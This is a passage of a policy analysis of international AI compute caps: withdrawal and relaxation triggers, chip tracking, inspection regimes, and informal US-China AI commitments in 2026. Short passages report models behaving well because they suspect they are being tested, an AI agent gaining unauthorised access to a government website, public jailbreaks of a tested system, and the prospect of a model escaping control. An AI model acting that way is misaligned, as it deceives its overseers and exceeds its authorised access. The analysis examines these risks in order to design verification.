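|---|---|---|---|
| START and New START, on US and Russian nuclear arms | 15 and 10 years, with extensions | Extraordinary events; six and three months' notice | None, but Russia suspended its participation in New START |
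| Washington Naval Treaty | At least 14 years | No reason needed; two years' notice | Japan's notice ended it for every member |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 years at first, now unlimited | Extraordinary events; three months' notice | North Korea, disputed |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Unlimited | Extraordinary events; twelve months' notice, or until any war the state is fighting ends | None |
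| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Unlimited | Extraordinary events; six months' notice | United States, 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Unlimited | Extraordinary events; three months' notice | None |
| Paris Agreement | Unlimited | Three-year wait, then one year's notice | United States, twice |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer and Montreal Protocol | Unlimited | Four-year wait, then one year's notice | None |

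Finke gives the NPT's notice period for withdrawal as six months, but Article X of the treaty requires three. A lack of withdrawals doesn't always mean that states are complying, because a government that cheats in secret has no need to leave. No state has left the Biological Weapons Convention, yet Boris Yeltsin admitted that Moscow had violated it.

Finke assumes that NATO's members and China have agreed to a compute cap, while a few weaker states outside the agreement could still develop frontier AI. He asks what should trigger an increase in the cap, and rates seven options on four criteria. He considers accuracy most important, meaning whether the trigger tracks the real danger. After that, he ranks how much freedom the trigger leaves governments, how easily members can verify it, and whether it has worked before.

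| What would relax the cap | Accuracy | Freedom | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No set condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Creation of a single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
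| A condition that members set later | n/a | High | n/a | Medium |

These ratings are Finke's own judgments, and some are debatable. He rates a record without incidents as easy to verify, yet notes that it may be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused the harm. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause incidents on purpose. A fixed end date is simple, but developers could spend the cap's final year preparing to race.

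Progress in safety is the most accurate trigger for relaxing the cap, but there is no agreed way to measure it. A treaty could require that paid testers fail to make a capable model produce harmful output. In one case that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours on a system, and no tester got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed its cap too soon. A treaty could instead require mathematical guarantees about a model's behaviour, a full explanation of how it produces its outputs, or the approval of an expert council, though governments might not share the council's view of the risk.

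He therefore recommends postponing the decision. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. These conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse, and severe harm to society. If members could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more or end it. Unlike the ozone convention, which also left hard decisions for later, Finke's plan would keep a limit in force while members negotiate.

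This plan is sensible given how little anyone knows about the right conditions. Its weak point is the fifth year, when members have to agree on either the new conditions or an extension. A member that wanted to resume training could refuse both and let the cap expire. It would be better if the cap continued for two years unless members agreed to end it, though governments might hesitate to sign on those terms.

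Members could also leave earlier, after extraordinary events, by giving four months' notice. Finke bases this period on the fastest data-centre construction so far. He has in mind an outsider that has acquired enough chips to match the leading members and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes twelve months. Even after a four-month build, the outsider would still have to train its model. If training took three months, members could wait seven months and still resume before the outsider finished, giving them more time to persuade it to stop.

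The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires a departing state to give twelve months' notice and surrender its AI chips. These terms would remove most of the benefit of leaving, and might keep a small state from doing so. But the United States or China would be unlikely to hand over its chips after deciding to leave, and nobody could safely force it to.

### Chip access and a double threshold

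Suppose a cap comes with better access to chips and cloud computing for members, while outsiders lose access altogether, and it takes effect only once both the United States and China have ratified it. Scher and colleagues propose similar rewards and export controls. For a reluctant state that would like to train a frontier model one day, such as India, suppose better access is worth 4 points, losing access is worth −5, and a permanent cap is worth −6. A cap that expires after five years is worth only −3. These numbers are invented for illustration.

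| Terms | Joins | Stays out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent cap only | −6 | 0 | Stay out |
| Permanent cap, better access for members | −2 | 0 | Stay out |
| Permanent cap, better access, no access for outsiders | −2 | −5 | Join |
| Five-year cap, better access for members | +1 | 0 | Join |
| Any of these, before the United States and China ratify | 0 | 0 | Wait |

Threats bring the state in under the permanent cap only by making it worse to stay out, so the state would probably look for other suppliers and leave once it found them. Shortening the cap to five years makes the state better off as a member, which gives it a reason to stay.

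The last row is a drawback of the threshold. Until both powers ratify, the treaty provides no benefits to members and no penalties for outsiders, so a reluctant state loses nothing by waiting. Negotiators could reduce this problem by giving states that ratify early the first claim on scarce chips. On the other hand, denying access works only if both powers take part, because otherwise an outsider that could not buy American chips might buy Chinese ones.

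The double threshold also protects each power from being bound without the other. Suppose a cap on both is worth 3 to the United States and 1 to China, while being bound alone would leave either of them worse off by 4. If the treaty could take effect after any five ratifications, whichever power ratified first would risk that loss. With the double threshold, the treaty binds nobody until both powers have ratified. This protection would help if each power were willing to stop as long as the other did.

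However, each power can also block the cap for everyone. China could demand concessions worth almost 3 before the United States would prefer no deal, and the United States could likewise demand almost 1 from China, so both might hold out for better terms. Domestic opponents could also block the cap, since 34 American senators would be enough to keep it from binding any country.

This veto is worth giving to the United States and China because a cap that left out either of them would achieve little. It would be a mistake to also require ratification by Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Their cooperation on chips matters a great deal, but they can provide it through export laws before they ratify, and each added requirement would give another government a veto. The United States and China would still have an effective veto after the treaty took effect, since either could give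 notice of withdrawal and the other would be very unlikely to continue alone.

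## Verification and what states will let others see

If the United States and China both ratified a compute cap, each would stay in only while it believed the other was complying. To support that belief, inspectors would have to detect breaches early enough for the other side to respond, without exposing secrets that a rival could use. These aims can conflict. A satellite can find a large data centre but can't show what its chips are computing. An audit of last year's electricity use might reveal a banned training run long after the model was finished. Inspectors with full access to the machines could catch the run on its first day, but they could also steal the models stored on them.

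How quickly inspectors need to detect cheating depends on what the cheater could gain before discovery. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, plans its visits around how quickly a state could turn each material into a bomb. It aims to detect the loss of separated plutonium within about a month, and of low-enriched uranium within about a year. An AI inspectorate would need to set its schedule in a similar way, but some banned training runs would take only days.

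### When inspections reveal too much

Rivals often keep arming even when both would save money by agreeing to stop. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states refuse inspections because inspectors would also learn other things, such as which targets to hit in a war. They find the usual explanation, fear of cheating, incomplete because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors in. An agreement has to allow enough access to reassure one side without making the other less secure, and sometimes no level of access does both.

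In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches. The first state complies if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. The attempt costs k, and success is worth G more than being caught and punished. S is the total the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, and δ is the discount factor. The left side is the reward a cheater expects to lose, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

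The deal also depends on limiting what inspectors learn. If inspections made the inspecting state much stronger, it would rather attack than keep the deal, and the inspected state would rather expel the inspectors and arm.

Suppose the future is worth 10 in total and δ is 0.9. A conflict would leave the watching state with 6 and the other with 3, and would waste 1. Secret arming costs 0.1 per period, and success raises the second state's value from 3 to 7. The model then gives these limits:

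| Chance that secret arming succeeds each period | Chance of detection needed | Most that inspections may add to the watching state's value in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | At least 61% | 0.31 |
| 25% | At least 85% | 0.11 |

In the model, when cheating works slightly faster, a deal requires inspectors to see much more while learning only about a third as much of military value. If inspectors learned nothing of military value, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. That result assumes that a state that has restrained itself can respond as fast as one that never did. This may not hold for AI, because a developer that had broken up its training team would need time to rebuild it.

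Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors until the American invasion in 2003. Almost all the visits it obstructed were to places such as Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that hid weapons and guarded him. He had reason to fear inspections, since the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams and was reportedly using visits to contact coup plotters. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the war would have been avoided if inspections had not threatened the regime, but this is hard to know because Washington also wanted Saddam gone for other reasons.

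Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They did not limit armies or air forces, because that would have required inspections. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were, and France would then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. Spying was enough to make a naval agreement possible, but it could not ensure strict compliance, since the United States missed most of Japan's violations.

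The third case is the Cold War. In the first talks on intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later decided they couldn't accept their own proposal either. The 1987 treaty allowed much less. At one Soviet missile plant, for example, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

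The documents from all three periods show that officials worried about what inspectors would see. They are weaker evidence that this worry decided the outcome, because a government that wants to keep arming can use secrecy as an excuse, and many of Eisenhower's officials preferred an arms race anyway. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in these periods account for about 40% of world military spending over two centuries, which makes the cases important but doesn't show that secrecy explains them.

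### Telling military and civilian uses apart

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examine which technologies make this problem worst. They studied 24 weapons technologies across 29 episodes, with some technologies studied at more than one point in time. They judged how easily outsiders could tell each technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armies and industries used it. Wide use makes inspections riskier because inspectors see more that is unrelated to the agreement.

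| | Uses easy to tell apart | Uses hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | 2 episodes, such as long-range missiles after 1970. States reached agreements with various kinds of monitoring. | 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology. Three led to agreements, either narrow bans or ones with intrusive inspections. |
| Many uses | 16 episodes, such as warships and aircraft. Many led to agreements, which relied on spying or restricted what inspectors could see. | 5 episodes, including cyber weapons and drones. The only agreement was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. |

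Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner a "dead zone". Their main example is anti-satellite weapons, which the superpowers failed to limit in three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The United States refused but could not show that the shuttle was harmless. Inspections might have helped, but the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that they could reveal too much about other military and civilian systems.

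They predict that AI will fall into the same zone, and advise governments to regulate how states use it instead of what they possess. The prediction goes beyond their data, which exclude technologies that only improve other weapons, as AI often does. The data also include only five episodes of the worst kind, and the researchers classified each technology themselves.

A more important limitation is that the prediction concerns military uses of AI, while a compute cap would apply to all large training runs. Inspectors therefore wouldn't need to know what a model was for. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1930s, when a ban on all motor vehicles would have made limits on tanks easy to check but done terrible harm to civilian life. A cap would do less harm because people could keep using existing models. But inspectors would still have to distinguish training from ordinary use,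 inside buildings full of commercial and possibly military secrets.

### Biological, chemical and nuclear inspections

Three groups of weapons show what different levels of inspection have achieved.

| Rules | What inspectors could check | Who accepted them |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Nothing | Almost every state, including the Soviet Union |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Declared weapons, their destruction, and civilian chemical plants; any site a member challenges | 193 states, but not Egypt, Israel or North Korea |
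| Nuclear safeguards before 1997 | Mainly declared material at declared sites | Nearly all Non-Proliferation Treaty members without nuclear weapons |
| Nuclear safeguards with the Additional Protocol | Also undeclared places, with environmental samples | More than 140 states, but not Syria; Iran signed and never ratified |

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after it joined the ban, and hid much of the work in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments suspected a breach but learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist defected ten years later. Members could have complained to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

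In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. It argued that inspections would expose biodefence work and company secrets without catching violators. This argument was at least partly right, because a small laboratory can make either vaccines or weapons and can quickly destroy the evidence.

Chemical weapons inspectors have done better with declared weapons than with undeclared ones. Scher and colleagues report that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared 97 production facilities and that most have verifiably been destroyed. By 2023 members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but inspectors kept finding gaps in its declaration, and international investigators blamed Syria for a sarin attack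 in 2017. Any member can demand an inspection of a suspected site in another member's territory, but none has ever done so.

Nuclear inspections once had a similar gap. Inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites while it ran a secret enrichment programme, which came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which requires broader declarations and lets inspectors visit other places at short notice. Soon after South Korea's protocol took effect in 2004, its government disclosed that scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000.

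The IAEA's Additional Protocol is voluntary, and states with something to hide have good reason to stay out. Syria, which did not accept it, very likely built a secret nuclear reactor at a site that Israel bombed in 2007. A clean record among the states that accept the protocol is therefore partly a selection effect.

### Do inspections deter states from joining?

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for inspections and still has more members than the Biological Weapons Convention, which does not. Bernauer and colleagues found no significant link between monitoring and how many states ratified environmental treaties. Neither comparison settles whether inspections deter states from joining, because negotiators tend to leave inspections out when important states would refuse them.

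A treaty can lose American support if verification would reveal too little about what other countries do or too much about what Americans do. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 on the condition that no samples leave the country, and Congress later let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. In 1999 the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban, partly because opponents said nobody could verify it. The United States later refused biological inspections as too intrusive.

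West Germany faced the same choice over the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to Vaynman and Volpe, its officials feared in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage. But they also saw that inspections could make an attack less likely by convincing Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb. Nuclear sites are isolated enough that inspectors would learn little about the rest of the army. Finke adds that governments accepted IAEA inspections because they considered nuclear war an unacceptable danger. If leaders came to see AI the same way, they would probably tolerate more inspection than they do now.

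In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that they become more likely when domestic politics makes a rival harder to predict. If a government is 90% sure that its rival would cheat, it doesn't negotiate. If a new leader in the rival state lowers that to 50%, an agreement is worth trying, but only with intrusive monitoring in case the rival does cheat. On this view, a change of leadership in Washington or Beijing could create an opening for a cap with intrusive inspections, even if nobody knew whether the new leader was more cooperative.

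During the Cold War, the United States, which was the more open country, generally wanted inspections and the Soviet Union resisted them. The positions might partly reverse for AI. American companies have the most valuable methods and models to lose, so the United States could try to keep inspectors away from its machines. China would have more to fear from inspectors who learned about its military or officials.

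### Finding the chips

Besides moving any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to a declared site, members of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would follow rules meant to stop chips from disappearing:

- Members have 120 days to find and declare these groups, and must then update the register at least every 90 days.
- They must give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and wait for approval.
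- Broken chips count as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction.
- Monitors follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. A factory that they can't monitor must stop making AI chips.

New chips are easier to track than chips that buyers already own, because their production depends on a few companies. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and ASML, in the Netherlands, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. China's own chip industry is a growing exception. For chips already sold, Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a site with 100,000 H100s and probably one with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

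We can compare these estimates with how long a secret group of chips would need to complete a banned run. The table assumes, as the draft does, that 16 H100s take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP and that larger groups work just as efficiently.

| Hidden H100s | Chance of finding them | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Low | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
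| 10,000 | Fairly high | 1 day | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Very high | 3 hours | 12 days |

The draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP leaves a wider margin of safety than a cap of 10^26 would, but it is far harder to verify. A hundred chips in an ordinary building could finish a banned run in four months. Under the higher cap, a cheater would need either several years or a site that spies would probably notice.

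Better algorithms gradually remove the advantage of the higher cap. If the compute a model requires falls threefold each year, the rate behind the draft's research ban, then a model that takes 10,000 chips today would need only 16 in just under six years, and anyone may keep that many without inspection. A dangerous model would then no longer need a large data centre, so it could be built even with the cap in force and inspectors finding every such centre.

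*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, covers only specialised AI chips. It leaves open whether someone could use consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors to break an agreement. That gap matters little at today's frontier but would matter a good deal after several years of better algorithms.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors have found the chips, they have to tell whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that critics of comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons often point out that AI is digital and hard to detect. Enriching uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find years later, whereas a developer can delete the records of a training run. Surprise visits are therefore less useful than continuous monitoring. The draft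 gives a state 24 hours to open a suspected site, which is ample time to erase a data centre's disks, though not to remove the data centre itself.

Inspectors could make training impractical by having slow cables fitted between chips and then checking that nobody replaces them. With current methods, training requires much faster connections than running a finished model does. A developer that learned to train over slow connections would get around this restriction, which is one reason the draft bans research on how to do so.

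Inspectors can also repeat some of the work. A developer declares its code and data and saves the model at regular intervals. Inspectors pick some intervals at random, rerun them on their own machines, and compare the results. If 5% of the intervals were falsely declared, checking 60 would give about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of catching at least one. But a cheater could declare every interval honestly and train a secret model on chips it had reported as idle. Inspectors would also have to measure electricity use and check that the declared work accounts for all of it.

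*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work, based on published research and 18 expert interviews. Each could in principle verify compliance on its own, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. The table combines this assessment with that of *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which also considers visits by inspectors.

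| Method | What works now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Visits by inspectors | Inspectors could start now | Visits take many staff and leave gaps between them |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | States could start with little preparation | Nobody knows how often these would catch a determined state |
| Power meters and repeated work | Meters could be added to existing chips | Tests that detect faked code and data |
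| Devices that read traffic between chips | Some versions could be added to existing chips | The devices, and ways to analyse what they record |
| Security features inside chips | Some are already common | Versions that a hostile state can't defeat |

Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chip features that would resist a capable state, and knew of little progress in the year after that estimate was published. Since then, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) has proposed monitoring the link between a whole data centre and the outside world, so that rivals wouldn't need to agree on a processor they both trust. This would produce raw evidence of how the chips are used, which inspectors would still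 have to check against the rules.

A cap could begin before this equipment is ready if states allowed more physical access. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that inspectors inside data centres can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. The draft by Scher and colleagues takes the same approach and would require any chips that inspectors could not adequately check to be switched off. But the extra access means that a cap signed soon would put secrets at greater risk than one signed after the equipment was ready.

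The equipment could reduce that exposure in the same way as the 1987 missile sensor. Both countries would examine a small group of computers, lock them inside the data centre, and let them analyse the developer's code and models. Only the result would leave the building. But each side would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the computers, and checking this could itself require sharing sensitive knowledge. Hatz describes research on American nuclear safety cooperation which found that complex technologies were harder to share because doing so took close technical work and a lot of trust.

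Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspectorate could also protect secrets by reporting only whether a state was complying. Iraq shows the weakness of this idea, because the CIA infiltrated the inspections there even though the inspectors worked for the United Nations. The draft relies on American and Chinese inspectors instead, which requires no neutral body but puts each country's experts in the other's data centres.

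### Watching research

The draft's ban on some AI research would be the hardest part to verify. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. Inspectors would interview researchers, track who employs them, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families would receive asylum.

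A group of a few hundred people is small enough to monitor, but the most useful ideas may come from someone outside it. AI research also resembles biology more than nuclear engineering, because it needs little special equipment and has many legitimate uses. Biopreparat employed thousands of people, and outsiders learned its true size from a defector. A group of twenty programmers would be much easier to hide, although they would eventually need chips to test their ideas at scale.

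AI systems that can do research make verification harder. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable of speeding up AI research much, so inspectors could largely ignore what people did with them. Models now do a growing share of the research at leading developers. A state could use permitted chips and an old model to look for better algorithms, and no human researcher would need to know enough to become a whistleblower. Inspectors would have to examine what models are working on, which would expose far more private and military information than checking whether the chips are being used for training.

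### Testing models

An agreement could instead regulate what models do. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to test whether a model makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, and to deal with any serious risk before wide release. Inspectors would have to confirm that the developer ran the tests properly and that the released model is the one it tested. They could check that the models match by comparing a short code computed from each model's weights, since altering the weights changes the code.

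It is harder to know whether a good test result means that the model is safe. The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, reports that frontier models are getting harder to oversee and that some often consider whether they are being tested. A model could behave well only because it suspects it is being tested, and then act differently in use. Tests can still show that a model is dangerous, but passing them is weak evidence that it is safe. A treaty that relied on tests alone would therefore give its members less assurance than one that also limited training.

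Some of the access inspectors would need already exists on a small scale. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. This is a useful precedent because a company with valuable secrets let outsiders see them and publish conclusions it did not control.

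Transparency conflicted with security even in this arrangement. When METR assessed the pace of Anthropic's research in November 2026, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence could have helped other developers move faster. Readers who trust METR can still accept its conclusions, but a Chinese official would have much less reason to accept them and would probably want a Chinese inspector to see the unredacted evidence.

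## Agreements that need no ratification

A compute cap with inspectors would probably take years to negotiate and ratify, but governments can make a promise in an afternoon if it doesn't have to be law. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its nuclear missiles from Turkey. When the ambassador later brought a letter recording the promise, Kennedy refused to accept it. The missiles were gone by the following April, and the American public learned of the deal only years later.

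### Why governments choose informal agreements

*Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (Lipson, 1991) discusses this case and gives four reasons for avoiding a treaty. Governments may want to keep a concession secret, reach agreement quickly, keep the terms easy to change, or avoid a domestic vote. A treaty in 1962 would have needed approval from two-thirds of the Senate during a crisis, for a concession likely to anger Turkey and other allies.

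The same features make such promises less reliable. A government damages its reputation less by breaking a promise that few people know about, and it can easily drop terms that are easy to revise.

Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, treat legal force as a matter of degree that depends on whether a rule legally binds states, how precise it is, and whether a third party has the power to interpret and apply it. An agreement can be weak on one of these and strong on the others. They expect states to prefer softer forms when they are unsure how an agreement will turn out, or when it touches their security. Both conditions hold for frontier AI. If better algorithms made a cap of 10^26 FLOP too loose within a year, two presidents could lower a non-binding cap by telephone, but an amended treaty might have to go back to the Senate.

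Whether an agreement is legally binding is also separate from how much it changes what states do. The Council of Europe's AI convention will bind its members but require little of them. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical ones from its surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. The two countries withdrew thousands of weapons without a treaty, a vote or an inspection.

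Without inspections, neither side could check whether the other kept its promises, and American officials later said that Russia had not kept all of them. It's unclear how much either announcement changed. The Soviet Union was breaking up, both governments feared losing control of small, portable weapons, and American nuclear artillery in Germany had lost most of its purpose. Both governments might have withdrawn many of these weapons anyway.

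### Whether informal agreements change conduct

Ratification research can't make predictions about non-binding agreements, because its data record how long each state takes to ratify, and states don't ratify non-binding agreements. Many of these agreements also have no public text. The UN Charter requires members to register their treaties but not their political understandings. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) describes how the US government long failed to collect even its own non-binding agreements in one place. Congress has required reports on the significant ones only since September 2023.

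Because of this gap, treaty data may understate how often rivals cooperate, if governments use informal deals for subjects too sensitive for a treaty. But if governments use informal deals mainly for promises they don't intend to keep, the data may overstate how sincere they are.

The direct evidence comes mostly from case studies. In 1987 the countries around the North Sea declared that they would halve the phosphorus and nitrogen they released into vulnerable waters by 1995. Victor, Raustiala and Skolnikoff, who edited a 1998 collection of studies on environmental commitments, concluded that such non-binding declarations could be more ambitious than treaties and still influence policy. This one seems to have worked where the cuts were fairly cheap. Most of the countries roughly met the phosphorus target, which they could do largely through better sewage treatment and cleaner detergents,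 but they missed the nitrogen target, which would have required large changes in farming.

There is better data on banking. In 1988 central bankers from the leading economies agreed, without a treaty, that international banks should hold capital equal to at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. A 1999 review led by Patricia Jackson for the Basel Committee found that the average ratio at large banks rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. But the average already exceeded the minimum in 1988, and investors were also pressing banks to hold more capital. National regulators could also apply the standard to banks they already supervised, an advantage that AI negotiators would lack.

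A simple calculation shows when a promise without penalties can be enough. Suppose mutual restraint is worth v to a state, stopping alone costs it 4, and racing is worth 0 whatever the other side does. If the state thinks the other will stop with probability q, it gains by stopping when:

vq − 4(1 − q) ≥ 0, or q ≥ 4 / (v + 4)

If v is 3 for the United States and 1 for China, the United States needs to be 57% confident that the other side will stop, and China 80%. A declaration that raised both from 50% to 65% would persuade the United States to stop but not China, so the United States would stop alone. Inspections might raise China's confidence the rest of the way. But if racing while the other side stops were worth 5 to the United States, no amount of confidence would make stopping the better choice, and a non-binding promise would be useless without a penalty.

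### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

According to Fudan University, the American and Chinese presidents agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to hold an AI dialogue, and officials held the first round in Geneva in May 2024. The next round depended on a new American administration wanting one. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes the talks then planned as the first AI dialogue under President Trump.

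At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Four months later, the Chinese list of what the leaders had agreed contained no such protocol. This is a reason to be cautious about later announcements that rest on Bessent's word alone.

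On 20 September, Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out chip export controls. China's commerce ministry said the two sides held their first AI dialogue during the same round of trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). So trade officials began the dialogue without addressing chip export controls, the main policy that connects trade to frontier AI.

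Both governments published their own versions of the outcome after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese text, in which AI is the seventh of eight items. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. In substance they match, and both include a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. But the next exchange is due by November in the White House version and in November in the Chinese one. The White House also called the technology "super intelligence", or SI, and said that both sides had agreed to the term, as Berkowitz reported, but the Chinese text refers to it as AI throughout.

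In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He described the alert channel between the two countries as a way to warn each other of serious incidents. He gave no start date and did not explain how officials would handle an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel.

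Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against safety risks from AI and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). That account doesn't mention the dialogue or the incident channel. Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though China's foreign ministry said he also called for cooperation on it (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

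The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. As quoted by AsiaOne, he first spoke of "any military decisions" and later of launching a "major military operation". A drone that picks its own target might violate the first version but not the second. The Chinese account of the meeting contains neither version. By contrast, both governments recorded it when Xi and President Biden affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

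| Commitment | Who has recorded it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both governments, in writing | Agenda and regular schedule |
| Incident channel | Both governments, in writing | Start date, staff, definition of an incident, what follows an alert |
| Exchange of testing practice | Bessent, as something he expected | Date and scope |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent, in an interview | Agreed text, and which decisions it covers |
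| Memorandum on military crisis communication | Both governments, as something to finish soon | The memorandum itself |

The missing definition matters because incidents are already happening. ChinaTechNews reports that in June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website. An American official could not tell from anything published so far whether to alert Beijing about a similar event. None of the five commitments limits how either country trains its models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

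### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement

Some commentators have compared the incident channel to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum establishing the hotline on 20 June 1963, after a crisis in which one of Khrushchev's messages took about half a day to reach the White House. The memorandum was legally binding but took effect on signature, without a Senate vote. It made each government responsible for keeping the link working and delivering messages promptly to its leader. An annex specified the cable route, the backup radio circuit and the teleprinters each side would supply. The link opened on 30 August, 71 days after signature, and operators tested it every hour.

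The leaders used the line in earnest during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, exchanging about twenty messages. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, President Johnson used it to explain why American aircraft were suddenly flying towards the ship. An AI alert might serve a similar purpose if a model escaped its developer's control and began attacking foreign computers. The victim would want to know quickly that no government had ordered the attack.

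A communication channel helps only if the other side answers. The American and Chinese defence ministries had had a telephone link since 2008, but in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 went further by setting rules of conduct. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other closely enough to collide. The agreement required both navies to keep clear of each other's formations, not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other's ships, and to give several days' notice of dangerous exercises. Naval officers reported incidents through attachés and met every year to review them. The agreement did not limit the size of either navy, and it needed no inspectors because captains could see whether another ship's guns were aimed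 at them.

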